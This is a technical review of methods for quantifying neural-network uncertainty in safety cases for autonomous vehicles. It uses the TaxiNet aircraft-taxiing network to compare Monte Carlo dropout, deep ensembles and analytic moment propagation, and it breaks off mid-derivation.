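# Quantifying neural-network uncertainty for the safety assurance of autonomous systems: analytic and sampling methods

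## What a safety case needs to know about a network's uncertainty

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. Uncertainty quantification means working out how far the network's output may be from the truth. This is useful when a network helps to steer a car, a drone or an aircraft. A network that estimates position from a camera image returns a number such as "2.1 metres left of the centreline" whether the image shows a clear runway at noon or a lens full of glare, so engineers cannot tell from the number alone which kind of image produced it.

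Two families of methods estimate a network's uncertainty. Sampling methods run the network many times, with varied inputs or weights, and measure the spread of the answers. Analytic methods calculate that spread, or limits on the output, from the network's equations. The better choice depends on how the result will be used, which for a safety-critical vehicle is usually in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines the term as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. For automated vehicles, the British standards body BSI's *safety case* (2023) gives nearly the same definition but requires only that the system be "acceptably safe". Both definitions limit the argument to a given application and environment, so an uncertainty figure is evidence only for the conditions in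 which it holds.

### An aircraft, a camera and a centreline

Much of the research uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that taxis an aircraft along a runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, describe a network that takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image it estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives one such control law as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the estimated cross-track error, θ the estimated heading error and φ the steering angle. The controller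 has no access to the true position, so if the network overstates p by one metre, φ changes by as much as it would for a real deviation of one metre.

Inside the network, the image passes through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units that all do the same small calculation. A unit takes the numbers a₁, a₂, … from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant b:

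z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The unit then applies a fixed function to the sum z, very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 3 and 2, weights 1 and −1, and b = 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the unit outputs 1.5. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. One run of the network from image to output is called a forward pass. If each unit only computed the weighted sum, uncertainty would be easy to track, because adding and scaling independent bell-shaped errors gives another bell-shaped error. The ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so the error in its output is generally no longer bell-shaped.

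A network's size greatly affects what anyone can calculate about it. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a runway network with an 8×16-pixel input, three hidden layers and 32 ReLU units in total, kept small partly so that verification software could check it faster. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) worked with a taxiing network of about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

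Asaadi and his co-authors also give an example of the claim that a safety case for such a system would need to support. They claim that the true cross-track error stays below 2 m, and they measure assurance as the probability that this claim holds. The claim concerns the aircraft, so the network's error matters through its effect on where the aircraft goes.

That effect can be large. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues ran more than 4,000 random 30-second trials in a flight simulator. Because they let the aircraft start up to 8 m off the line, they relaxed the requirement to reaching the 1.5 m band within ten seconds and staying there. Only 55.2% of the runs met it, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. When the team replayed the failures using the true position instead of the network's estimates, the controller succeeded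 every time, so the fault lay in the network. Performance was poor in the dim light of early morning. It fluctuated on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow crossed the picture, and the fluctuation vanished once the team switched off shadows in the simulator. The aircraft also veered off about 1,450 m down the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings are obscured.

All of this happened within what Fremont and colleagues treated as TaxiNet's normal operating regime. Such a regime is usually called the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as weather, place and time of day. A safety case covers that domain, but the domain can be hard to define. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers often turn to machine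 learning precisely because they cannot specify the domain in full and have to let the network learn from examples. It is easy to write "daylight, dry or wet, this runway", but harder to specify which images that phrase includes.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), a white paper on engineering safe autonomous systems, traces the difficulty to an operating domain that nobody can fully predict, sensors that give a noisy and partial view of it, and the learned function that interprets the sensor data. For the network itself, it helps to separate three sources of uncertainty because they call for different remedies.

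Input uncertainty is doubt about the true value of the network's input. TaxiNet's camera adds noise, so the same position could have produced a slightly different image. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking networks by sampling, represents this by adding normally distributed noise to every pixel. The weights stay fixed, and the task is to find how much the output changes.

Weight uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights the limited training data support. Many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well but may give different outputs for a new image. The output can therefore be uncertain even when the input is known exactly.

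Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system encounters in operation and the data used for training or testing. It is different from leaving the operational design domain, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a runway with fresh paint may lie inside the stated domain even though no such runway appears in the training set. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guerin, also caution that a network can handle some unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones, so a detector of unfamiliar images is at best a rough detector of errors.

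The machine-learning literature more often divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise that more training data would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Roughly, sensor noise is aleatoric and weight uncertainty is epistemic. Distribution shift usually counts as epistemic too. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lists it as a source of epistemic uncertainty, along with a finite training set and mistaken modelling assumptions, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats it as doubt about the model's domain of validity.

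One difficulty with relying on the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" is that the boundary between them depends on what one chooses to measure. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the measured inputs, and everything else as epistemic. Under that definition, uncertainty about the roll of a fair die is purely aleatoric, but if somebody measures all the relevant physical quantities, the roll is deterministic and no aleatoric uncertainty remains. Similarly, more images from a runway camera will not remove its noise, but a second sensor might. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accordingly treats the boundary as a modelling choice by the analyst.

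A second difficulty is that researchers attach the labels to different quantities. The most common formula splits the entropy H of a prediction (entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is) as follows:

H(y) = average of H(y | θ) + I(y; θ)

Here y is the outcome and θ the weights. The average term, labelled aleatoric, is the spread that would remain if one knew the right weights. The mutual information I(y; θ), labelled epistemic, is how much the outcome would reveal about the weights. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that with finite data these terms only estimate how much uncertainty further data would leave and how much it would remove, and that the estimates can be badly wrong. Different definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also give opposite results. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner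 that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each certain of a different answer. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means a quantity that shrinks with the number of models still possible.

For safety work, the most important objection is that whether more data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All training data come from input 0, where the label is a fair coin toss. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect on anything at input 0. The mutual-information formula classifies all the uncertainty about the label at input 1, one bit, as epistemic. A single example from input 1 would remove this uncertainty, but more examples from input 0 would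 not reduce it, however many were collected.

Young's own calculations show that this is an extreme case. If even a small fraction of the training data comes from input 1, the uncertainty does shrink with more data, though the number of examples needed grows as that fraction falls. Still, TaxiNet's retraining looks rather like it. Fremont and colleagues built a new training set of the same size as the old one but spread over the full range of weather, light and positions. The share of runs that met the relaxed requirement rose from about 55% to 82%, and departures from the runway fell from 9.1% to 3.9%. Since the new set was no larger, the gain came from using different images. A variant with more evenly spaced samples brought departures down to 0.6%, but the network still failed at the intersection at 1,450 m, and the team then built a training set that over-represented that stretch. Calling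 the problem "epistemic" would have been correct but would have helped little in solving it. The plainer terms "noise", "scarce data" and "unfamiliar conditions" are better for a safety case because each identifies something an engineer can change.

### A value for each prediction and a rate for the system

A safety case may need uncertainty in two different forms. During operation, the vehicle can use an uncertainty value that comes with each prediction and changes from image to image. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network that finds the corners of a runway in an image and outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate. The software gives less weight to corners with larger standard deviations when it calculates the aircraft's position. The standard deviations also feed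 a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system in operation and triggers a safe response. This monitor rejects sets of corners that do not fit the known shape of the runway.

Such values are useful if they are well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, errors predicted to occur 5% of the time do occur about 5% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are likely to be wet. Valentin and colleagues therefore also check that the standard deviations are small. They warn that calibration holds only on data for which the network generalises well, and that in unfamiliar conditions the network may be highly confident and severely wrong, so they added the geometric check. Computing time is also a constraint,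 and *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), which carries the uncertainty of runway corners through to the aircraft's position, requires that the uncertainty estimates not slow down the underlying detector.

Before deployment, a safety case needs a single probability or rate of failure across the system's whole operational design domain. That figure depends on how common each condition is. Fremont and colleagues' 9.1% comes from simulations in which every start position up to 8 m from the centreline was equally likely. If pilots lined the aircraft up properly before handing over, the distribution of start positions would be different, and so would the figure.

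Aviation also demands very low failure rates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives the target for transport-category aircraft as no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour, and argues that evaluation on held-out data cannot suffice for an assurance case. One reason is that a test on ten thousand images will probably show no failures whether the network fails once in a million images or once in a billion. An engineer also cannot get the rate per flight hour by adding up the per-image values, because errors can persist across successive images that share the same shadow, while the controller may correct an isolated error.

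### Estimates, confidence bounds and guarantees

Whichever form the number takes, its strength as evidence depends on what stands behind it.

An estimate is a best available value with no proven limit on its error. The standard deviation that Valentin and colleagues' network gives for a runway corner and the probability that Asaadi and colleagues calculate for their 2 m claim are both estimates. Estimates can be very good, and testing can make them credible for conditions like those of the test, but anyone who bases an argument on one has to explain why its error is small enough.

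A statistical confidence bound is a limit computed from random samples by a procedure whose error rate does not exceed a stated value. Suppose 3,000 independent simulated taxi runs, drawn at random from the intended conditions, all stay on the runway. If the true probability of leaving the runway were 0.001 or more, this result would occur less than 5% of the time. The engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.001. Over many uses, the procedure will give a false limit at most 5% of the time. This error rate accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for simulator errors such as wrongly rendered shadows.

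A guaranteed bound is a limit proved to hold for every case covered by stated assumptions. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* aims to prove that the taxiing aircraft will not leave the runway and that the controller will guide it towards the centre. A sceptical reviewer of such a proof should examine its assumptions. Valentin and colleagues note that formal proofs often need strong assumptions and have difficulty scaling to complex systems, where failure searches and failure-rate estimates from samples cope better.

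Analytic and sampling methods differ in how they obtain a number, but the analytic number is not necessarily more reliable. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) calculates the mean and covariance of each layer's output without sampling, but does so "under certain assumptions". If the assumptions fail, the formula returns a precise but wrong answer. For example, suppose a unit adds two pixels, each with a noise variance of 1. A formula that treats the noise as independent gives a variance of 2 for the sum. If the noise comes from a passing cloud that brightens both pixels by the same random amount, the true variance is 4.

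Sampling methods also vary in strength. Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the forward pass with randomly switched-off units, and ensembles of separately trained networks both yield a spread that engineers read as uncertainty, but that spread is an estimate. The 3,000 taxi runs are also repeated trials, and they yield a valid confidence bound. A system can combine weaker and stronger methods. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a taxiing network estimates probabilities for five bands of lateral position. A conformal procedure, which is a statistical method, then uses further data to turn these estimates into sets of answers with a stated error rate.

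### A two-unit network with a known answer

Nobody knows the true failure probability of a network with two million parameters, so it is hard to tell how far off a method's estimate is. We can check the estimate on a very small network. Let the input x be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum.

For x = 2 the units give 2 and 0, and for x = −2 they give 0 and 2. The output is 2 in both cases. The two units are never positive together, and the output always equals |x|, the absolute value of x. An output above 3 counts as unsafe.

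In a runway setting, x could be the aircraft's signed offset from the centreline, in units of half a metre. The network then converts an offset to the left or right into a distance, and the limit of 3 corresponds to 1.5 m, Boeing's limit for TaxiNet. The normal distribution is an assumption of the example, not a finding about the real system.

The output exceeds 3 when x is above 3 or below −3. For a standard normal x, each has probability 0.00135, so the true unsafe probability is 0.0027, or about one case in 370. The weights are fixed and the distribution of x is known exactly, so the only uncertainty is in the input, and any difference between a method's answer and 0.0027 is the method's error.

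## Estimating uncertainty by running the network many times

The most direct way to estimate how often the two-unit network exceeds its limit of 3 is to run it on many values of x drawn from the normal distribution and count the outputs above 3. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 27 will exceed the limit, give or take five, which gives an estimated probability of roughly 0.0022 to 0.0032. The method doesn't use the network's equations, so it works the same way for a network with two million parameters.

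The recipe does need a distribution to draw from. For sensor noise, engineers can often measure one, for example by pointing a fixed camera at a fixed scene and comparing the frames. Weights are harder. Training produces a single setting of the weights and gives no indication of which other settings would have fitted the data as well. Bayesian statistics at least defines the distribution one would want. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data, and then shifts probability towards the settings that explain the training data well. The result is the posterior. A network whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of having single values is a Bayesian neural network, and its prediction is an average over the posterior:

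p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | data) dW

Here W stands for all the network's weights. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles both replace the posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample from, and most of the dispute about them concerns how well this distribution approximates the posterior.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step the software sets a random selection of units to zero, which stops the network from depending heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and reading the variation in the answers as uncertainty. For one input x the procedure is:

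1. For every unit in the layers that use dropout, draw a mask value, which is 0 with probability p (the dropout rate) and 1 otherwise.
2. Multiply each unit's output by its mask value and divide by 1 − p, so that the average output stays the same.
3. Finish the forward pass and record the result.
4. Repeat with fresh masks until there are T results.

If fₜ is the result of pass number t, the estimates are

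mean = (1/T) Σ fₜ

variance = (1/T) Σ fₜ² − mean² + 1/τ

The sample variance of the T results represents weight uncertainty. The constant 1/τ represents noise in the training targets. It is the same for every input, so the basic method cannot account for glare making some images noisier than others.

In the two-unit network with x = 2 and p = 0.1, the output is 2/0.9 = 2.22 when the mask keeps the one active unit and 0 when it drops it. Over many passes, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.67.

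Much of the method's popularity comes from its convenience. Engineers train and store only one network, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they can even apply the method to an existing network by enabling dropout when the network runs. But this shortcut can fail. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) added random masks to object detectors that others had trained. With little further training, the detectors tolerated dropout rates of only about 0.01, and the team had to fine-tune two of the three for 20 passes through the data.

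### The Bayesian interpretation of dropout

Why should randomly deleted units tell anyone about weight uncertainty? Gal and Ghahramani's answer is that training with dropout amounts to variational inference. This technique replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they are identical. The posterior itself is unknown, but minimising its divergence from q is equivalent to minimising a quantity that does not contain it:

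−∫ q(W) log p(data | W) dW + KL(q(W) ‖ prior)

The integral term is large if weights drawn from q fit the data badly, and the KL term is large if q is far from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that matches dropout exactly. Each column of a weight matrix holds the weights that carry one unit's output to the next layer. Under q, that column keeps its learned values with probability 1 − p and is zero otherwise, so drawing weights from q is the same as drawing a dropout mask. Approximating the integral with a single random mask per training example gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The KL term becomes, approximately, a penalty on squared weights, which most engineers already use as weight decay. On this account, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted q, and each of the T passes uses weights drawn from it.

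The derivation also gives a value for the noise constant:

τ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nλ)

N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and l is a length-scale expressing prior beliefs about how fast the function varies. In their benchmark tests, Gal and Ghahramani chose the τ that gave the best likelihood on validation data. Some of the quality of the resulting error bars therefore comes from tuning τ, regardless of how much the predictions vary across masks.

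Two steps of the argument are open to challenge. First, the KL term is not properly defined, because a dropout-style q puts all its probability on a finite list of weight settings while the prior is continuous. Müller and colleagues concede this for their own extension of the method and call the standard training procedure a "practical proxy" for the Bayesian objective. Second, the posterior belongs to a particular model, a deep Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions), whose properties depend on the network's design. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with different units on the same set of about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extended the predictions beyond the data. With ReLU units the spread grew with distance from the data, but with tanh units, whose outputs level off, it stayed bounded.

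### Deep ensembles

An ensemble avoids random masks by training several complete networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks as a default. All five train on the full dataset and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Statisticians more often give each model its own random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made the results worse in the paper's experiments.

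Each network produces two outputs, a prediction μ and a variance σ² for the noise around it. Training minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

averaged over the examples. The fraction becomes large if σ is small and the error is big, and the logarithm grows with σ, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error for inputs of that kind. No one has to supply the correct σ.

To combine the members, one averages their predictions to get μ* and computes the total variance as

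σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The total variance of an ensemble's prediction is the average noise variance that its members predict plus the variance between their predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls the first part aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose five networks put the aircraft 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.6 m from the centreline, and each predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.3 m. The mean is 2.2 m, the average noise variance is 0.09 m² and the variance between the predictions is 0.044 m². The total variance is 0.134 m², or a standard deviation of about 0.37 m.

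Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors compared five-member ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression datasets. The ensembles matched or beat dropout on likelihood, a score that rewards accurate predictions with appropriate error bars. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 1.38 for the ensemble and 1.99 for dropout, even though the ensemble's typical error was larger, at 2.09 against 1.66. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of training separate networks, because the ensemble members learned a noise level for each input while dropout used a single constant. Adding more networks brought diminishing returns. On ImageNet photographs, one network misclassified 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%.

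### Variants that share weights

Five networks take five times as much computation to train and five times as much memory to store as one, so researchers have looked for ensembles whose members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix W per layer and gives each member two short vectors, r and s. The member's weight in row a and column b is W's entry there multiplied by the a-th entry of r and the b-th entry of s. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members with separate matrices need 4 million numbers, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000.

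*GroupEnsemble* (2026) applies a similar computation-saving approach to DETR, a family of object detectors that find objects with a set of learned queries. Several groups of queries pass independently through one shared decoder, so a single forward pass produces several sets of detections.

Other variants change what the random masks remove. Critics have blamed dropout's poor calibration on passes that are too similar, and *VOLTA* (2026) describes a 2019 proposal to drop whole blocks, channels or layers instead of single units. Stochastic depth, which Müller and colleagues studied, is a method of this kind. Many modern networks consist of blocks that each add a correction F(x) to their input x. With stochastic depth, each block computes x + b·F(x), where b is randomly 0 or 1, so each pass skips a different set of blocks.

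### The error from too few passes

All these methods estimate a standard deviation from a finite number of results, and the estimate changes if one repeats the exercise. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the typical relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about

1 / √(2(T − 1))

The estimated standard deviation has a typical relative error of 35% for five passes, 24% for ten, 10% for fifty and 2% for a thousand. Halving the error takes about four times as many passes. A band two standard deviations either side of the prediction should contain the truth about 95% of the time, but if ten passes give a standard deviation that is 24% too low, the band will contain it only about 87% of the time. Dividing by T instead of T − 1, as the formulas above do, also makes the estimated variance too small, by 20% on average with five ensemble members.

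The estimated spread can be much less accurate when the outputs are far from normally distributed. In the two-unit network with p = 0.1, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten masks in a row keep the active unit. The ten outputs are then identical, and the estimated spread is zero. With fifty passes, the chance drops to 0.5%.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs, though they considered ten enough for a reasonable estimate. In *Dropout Strikes Back*, Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov (2020) found that on one dataset, about naval propulsion plants, the likelihood score was still improving after 100 passes. They traced the slow convergence to groups of units with strongly correlated outputs, because a mask that deletes most of such a group changes the layer's sum a great deal. They therefore draw masks that keep dissimilar units. On six regression datasets, some version of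 this method always scored best at 10, 30 and 100 passes, and one version already worked well at ten. But the masks come from a different distribution from the one used in training, so the method changes the original calculation as well as speeding it up. For this reason, they treat the masked networks as an ensemble and ask which members give the most useful spread.

In other experiments, the number of passes hardly mattered. Müller and colleagues varied T from 5 to 20 on object detectors and saw only a minor effect. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested dropout and ensembles on three-dimensional detection of road users and found no improvement from doubling the passes from 6 to 12; both methods remained mostly overconfident. More passes probably helped little because most of the error came from what the passes were sampling or from how the software merged the results.

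### Dropout's spread and the amount of data

As T grows, the sample standard deviation converges to the standard deviation under q. This equals the standard deviation under the true posterior only if q matches that posterior. In the two-unit network the weights are given, so the correct weight uncertainty is zero. Dropout nevertheless gives a standard deviation at x = 2 of 0.67 with a rate of 0.1, 1.0 with a rate of 0.2 and 2.0 with a rate of 0.5. Even a million passes would only estimate these values more precisely.

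Training with dropout might have steered that network away from weights so sensitive to a single unit, but it doesn't guarantee that the spread matches the correct uncertainty. For example, suppose a network has one unit that always outputs 1 and one weight, and is trained with dropout and squared error to predict the average of noisy measurements whose mean is 2. It learns to output 2 if the mask keeps the unit and 0 if it doesn't. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the spread is 0.6 whether the network was trained on a hundred measurements or a million. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, the correct uncertainty about the mean is about 0.1 after a hundred measurements and 0.001 after a million.

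*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a general version of this. Repeating every training example many times leaves the distribution of dropout outputs exactly the same, because duplicates don't change the average loss, so the same weights minimise it, and the dropout rate was fixed in advance. The paper calls this lemma "somewhat contrived", and new images that differ from the old ones do change the weights and may change the spread. Still, a safety engineer who collects ten times more images of the runway intersection where TaxiNet failed would expect the uncertainty there to fall, and nothing in the method ensures that it will. An earlier reinforcement-learning paper, *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), describes the cause more informally, saying that dropout only perturbs the network locally around a single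 fit.

Defenders of dropout have several replies. Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on the carbon dioxide data, using tanh units, and found that the spreads differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. That is reassuring, but it is one small dataset. A more thorough answer came from Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, who made the rate itself something the network learns. A mask value is either 0 or 1, and training cannot adjust p through such a jump because there is no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a smooth quantity

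z = sigmoid( (1/t) [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] )

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a small constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For small t, z is close to 1 (drop the unit) with probability about p and close to 0 otherwise. Training can then tune p along with the weights, and the uncertainty can adapt as data accumulate. Osband and his co-authors accept that this improves the approximation, but point out that there is no guarantee on how fast it improves or how far it remains from exact Bayesian inference.

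The remaining reply is to give up the Bayesian claim. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, so dropout with an untuned rate is more plausibly an ensemble of networks that share weights. This seems the safer reading for an assurance argument. An engineer who presents the spread as a posterior has to defend the prior, the form of q and the treatment of the KL term, and should also show on held-out data that the spread tracks the errors. An engineer who presents it as a score has to show only that it tracks the errors.

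### Ensemble members that agree and are wrong

The same question arises for ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe theirs as non-Bayesian, although later authors often treat the members as rough draws from the posterior. Whatever the interpretation, a simple identity limits what disagreement can show. If y is the true value, then

(1/M) Σ (μₘ − y)² = (μ* − y)² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The average squared error of the ensemble members equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance around that mean. An ensemble measures only the variance, and the error of the mean can be any size. If the aircraft in the earlier example is really 3.0 m from the centreline, the mean is wrong by 0.8 m, while the members differ from one another by only about 0.2 m.

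Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained networks to predict how far a point on a car's bumper beam moves during a crash, as a fast substitute for a physical simulation. Chavare ran 90 simulations with different steel thicknesses, using 85 for training and five for testing. The study compared a ten-member ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which used learned dropout rates and 50 passes. Both methods used the same network design. The ensemble was more accurate, with an average error of 2.89% against 4.50%, but its band of two standard deviations contained the simulated displacement at only 42.2% of time steps, compared with a target of about 95%. In two of the test crashes, nine of the ten members agreed almost perfectly and shared the same bias, so the band was 2 to 4 mm wide and missed the simulated displacement at about 95% of time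 steps. The tenth member had trained badly, and in the other three crashes it widened the band enough to raise coverage to about two thirds.

The dropout bands contained the truth at every time step. Chavare concludes that only dropout gave a trustworthy uncertainty estimate, but the evidence for dropout is weaker than the evidence against the ensemble. The dropout bands were almost twice as wide on average as the ensemble's (13.75 mm against 7.65 mm), and successive time steps in one crash are so closely related that the test amounts to little more than five observations. The narrowest dropout band was for a crash with an above-average error. The learned dropout rates also depend on a penalty whose strength Chavare set by hand. Because that strength does not change with the number of simulations, Osband's duplication argument still applies. The ensemble's members predicted no noise variance,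 so its band reflected only their disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had shown on a small example that this works less well than learning the variance.

Members can also agree because nothing in training makes them differ. Osband and colleagues give the example of a learning agent that has never received a reward. Every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. To prevent this, they add a fixed random function to each member and train the sum to fit slightly perturbed data. Training cancels the random functions near the data, so the members agree there, but elsewhere these functions keep the predictions different. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this method samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, but there is no such result for deep networks. The method would not have removed the bias in Chavare's ensemble unless that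 bias varied between members.

Some users of ensembles therefore make only a modest claim. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a study of stop-sign detection, calls the standard deviation across its models a "heuristic surrogate" for their unknown uncertainties.

### Recent comparisons

Chavare's ranking of the two methods is unusual. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls ensembles the de facto gold standard but notes that their advantage shrinks once each member is properly calibrated. A controlled test by Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, supports the usual ranking. They trained the same medium-sized image classifier, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs with each method, using five random seeds. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence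 and its accuracy within groups of predictions of similar confidence. The disagreement column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all members predict the same probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 |
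| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.002 |

The ensemble's calibration error is a third of dropout's, and the difference is much larger than the variation between seeds. BatchEnsemble hardly improves on a single network. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed, so the method saved memory but lost the diversity that makes an ensemble useful. They caution that BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

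Whether dropout or an ensemble gives better-calibrated uncertainty sometimes depends on the network. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compares ten dropout passes with four-member ensembles for detecting heart murmurs in noisy recordings. The ensemble had the lower calibration error with HMS-Net (0.314 against 0.328), while dropout had the lower error with a BiLSTM (0.210 against 0.222). Each ordering held at every type and level of noise tested. All four figures are poor, and the gap between the two networks, about 0.1, was several times larger than the gap between the methods. An engineer choosing between dropout and an ensemble for that task would therefore gain more by changing the network first.

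Object detection, which matters more for vehicles, involves further choices that can affect the results more than the method does. Müller and colleagues compared ordinary dropout, block dropout and stochastic depth on three detectors, using the COCO collection of everyday scenes. On YOLOv8x, stochastic depth was better calibrated than dropout, with a calibration error of 0.035 against 0.060, but dropout was slightly better at detection, with a mean average precision of 0.505 against 0.496. On Faster R-CNN, dropout was better calibrated, with an error of 0.213 against 0.247. These figures compare the best configuration of each method, so the dropout rates and the affected layers also differ. On YOLOv8x, dropout acted on the last 15 layers at a rate of 0.20, and stochastic depth on the first 15 at 0.05. The team also selected the configurations on the same validation images used to score them,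 which tends to make them all look better than they are.

A detector also returns a list of boxes whose length can vary between passes, so software has to match the boxes that show the same object before a spread can be calculated. *Query2Uncertainty* attributes much of the poor performance of dropout and ensembles in crowded traffic scenes to this step. The rule for merging boxes can also hide disagreement. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) uses ensembles of four networks that find cars in laser-scanner data, and forms a detection only if at least three of the four contribute a matching box. If three networks find a car, it receives an uncertainty score of at least 0.25 because the fourth missed it. If only two find it, the ensemble returns no detection and therefore no uncertainty score, even though the networks are evenly split on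 whether the car is there.

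## Calculating how input noise spreads through a network

Moment propagation replaces the many forward passes of a sampling method with a single calculation. It starts with the mean and covariance of the network's input and computes the mean and covariance of each layer's output from those of the previous layer. The weights stay fixed, so the result covers only uncertainty that comes from the input, such as the effect of camera noise on an estimated distance from the centreline.

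The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance matrix S of an image has the variance of each pixel on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of pixels elsewhere.

### One layer of the calculation

A layer first computes its weighted sums, y = Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and b the constants. If the input x has mean m, the sums have mean Wm + b, because averaging works through addition and scaling. The deviation of y from its mean is therefore W(x − m), and its covariance is

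average of W(x − m)(x − m)ᵀWᵀ = WSWᵀ

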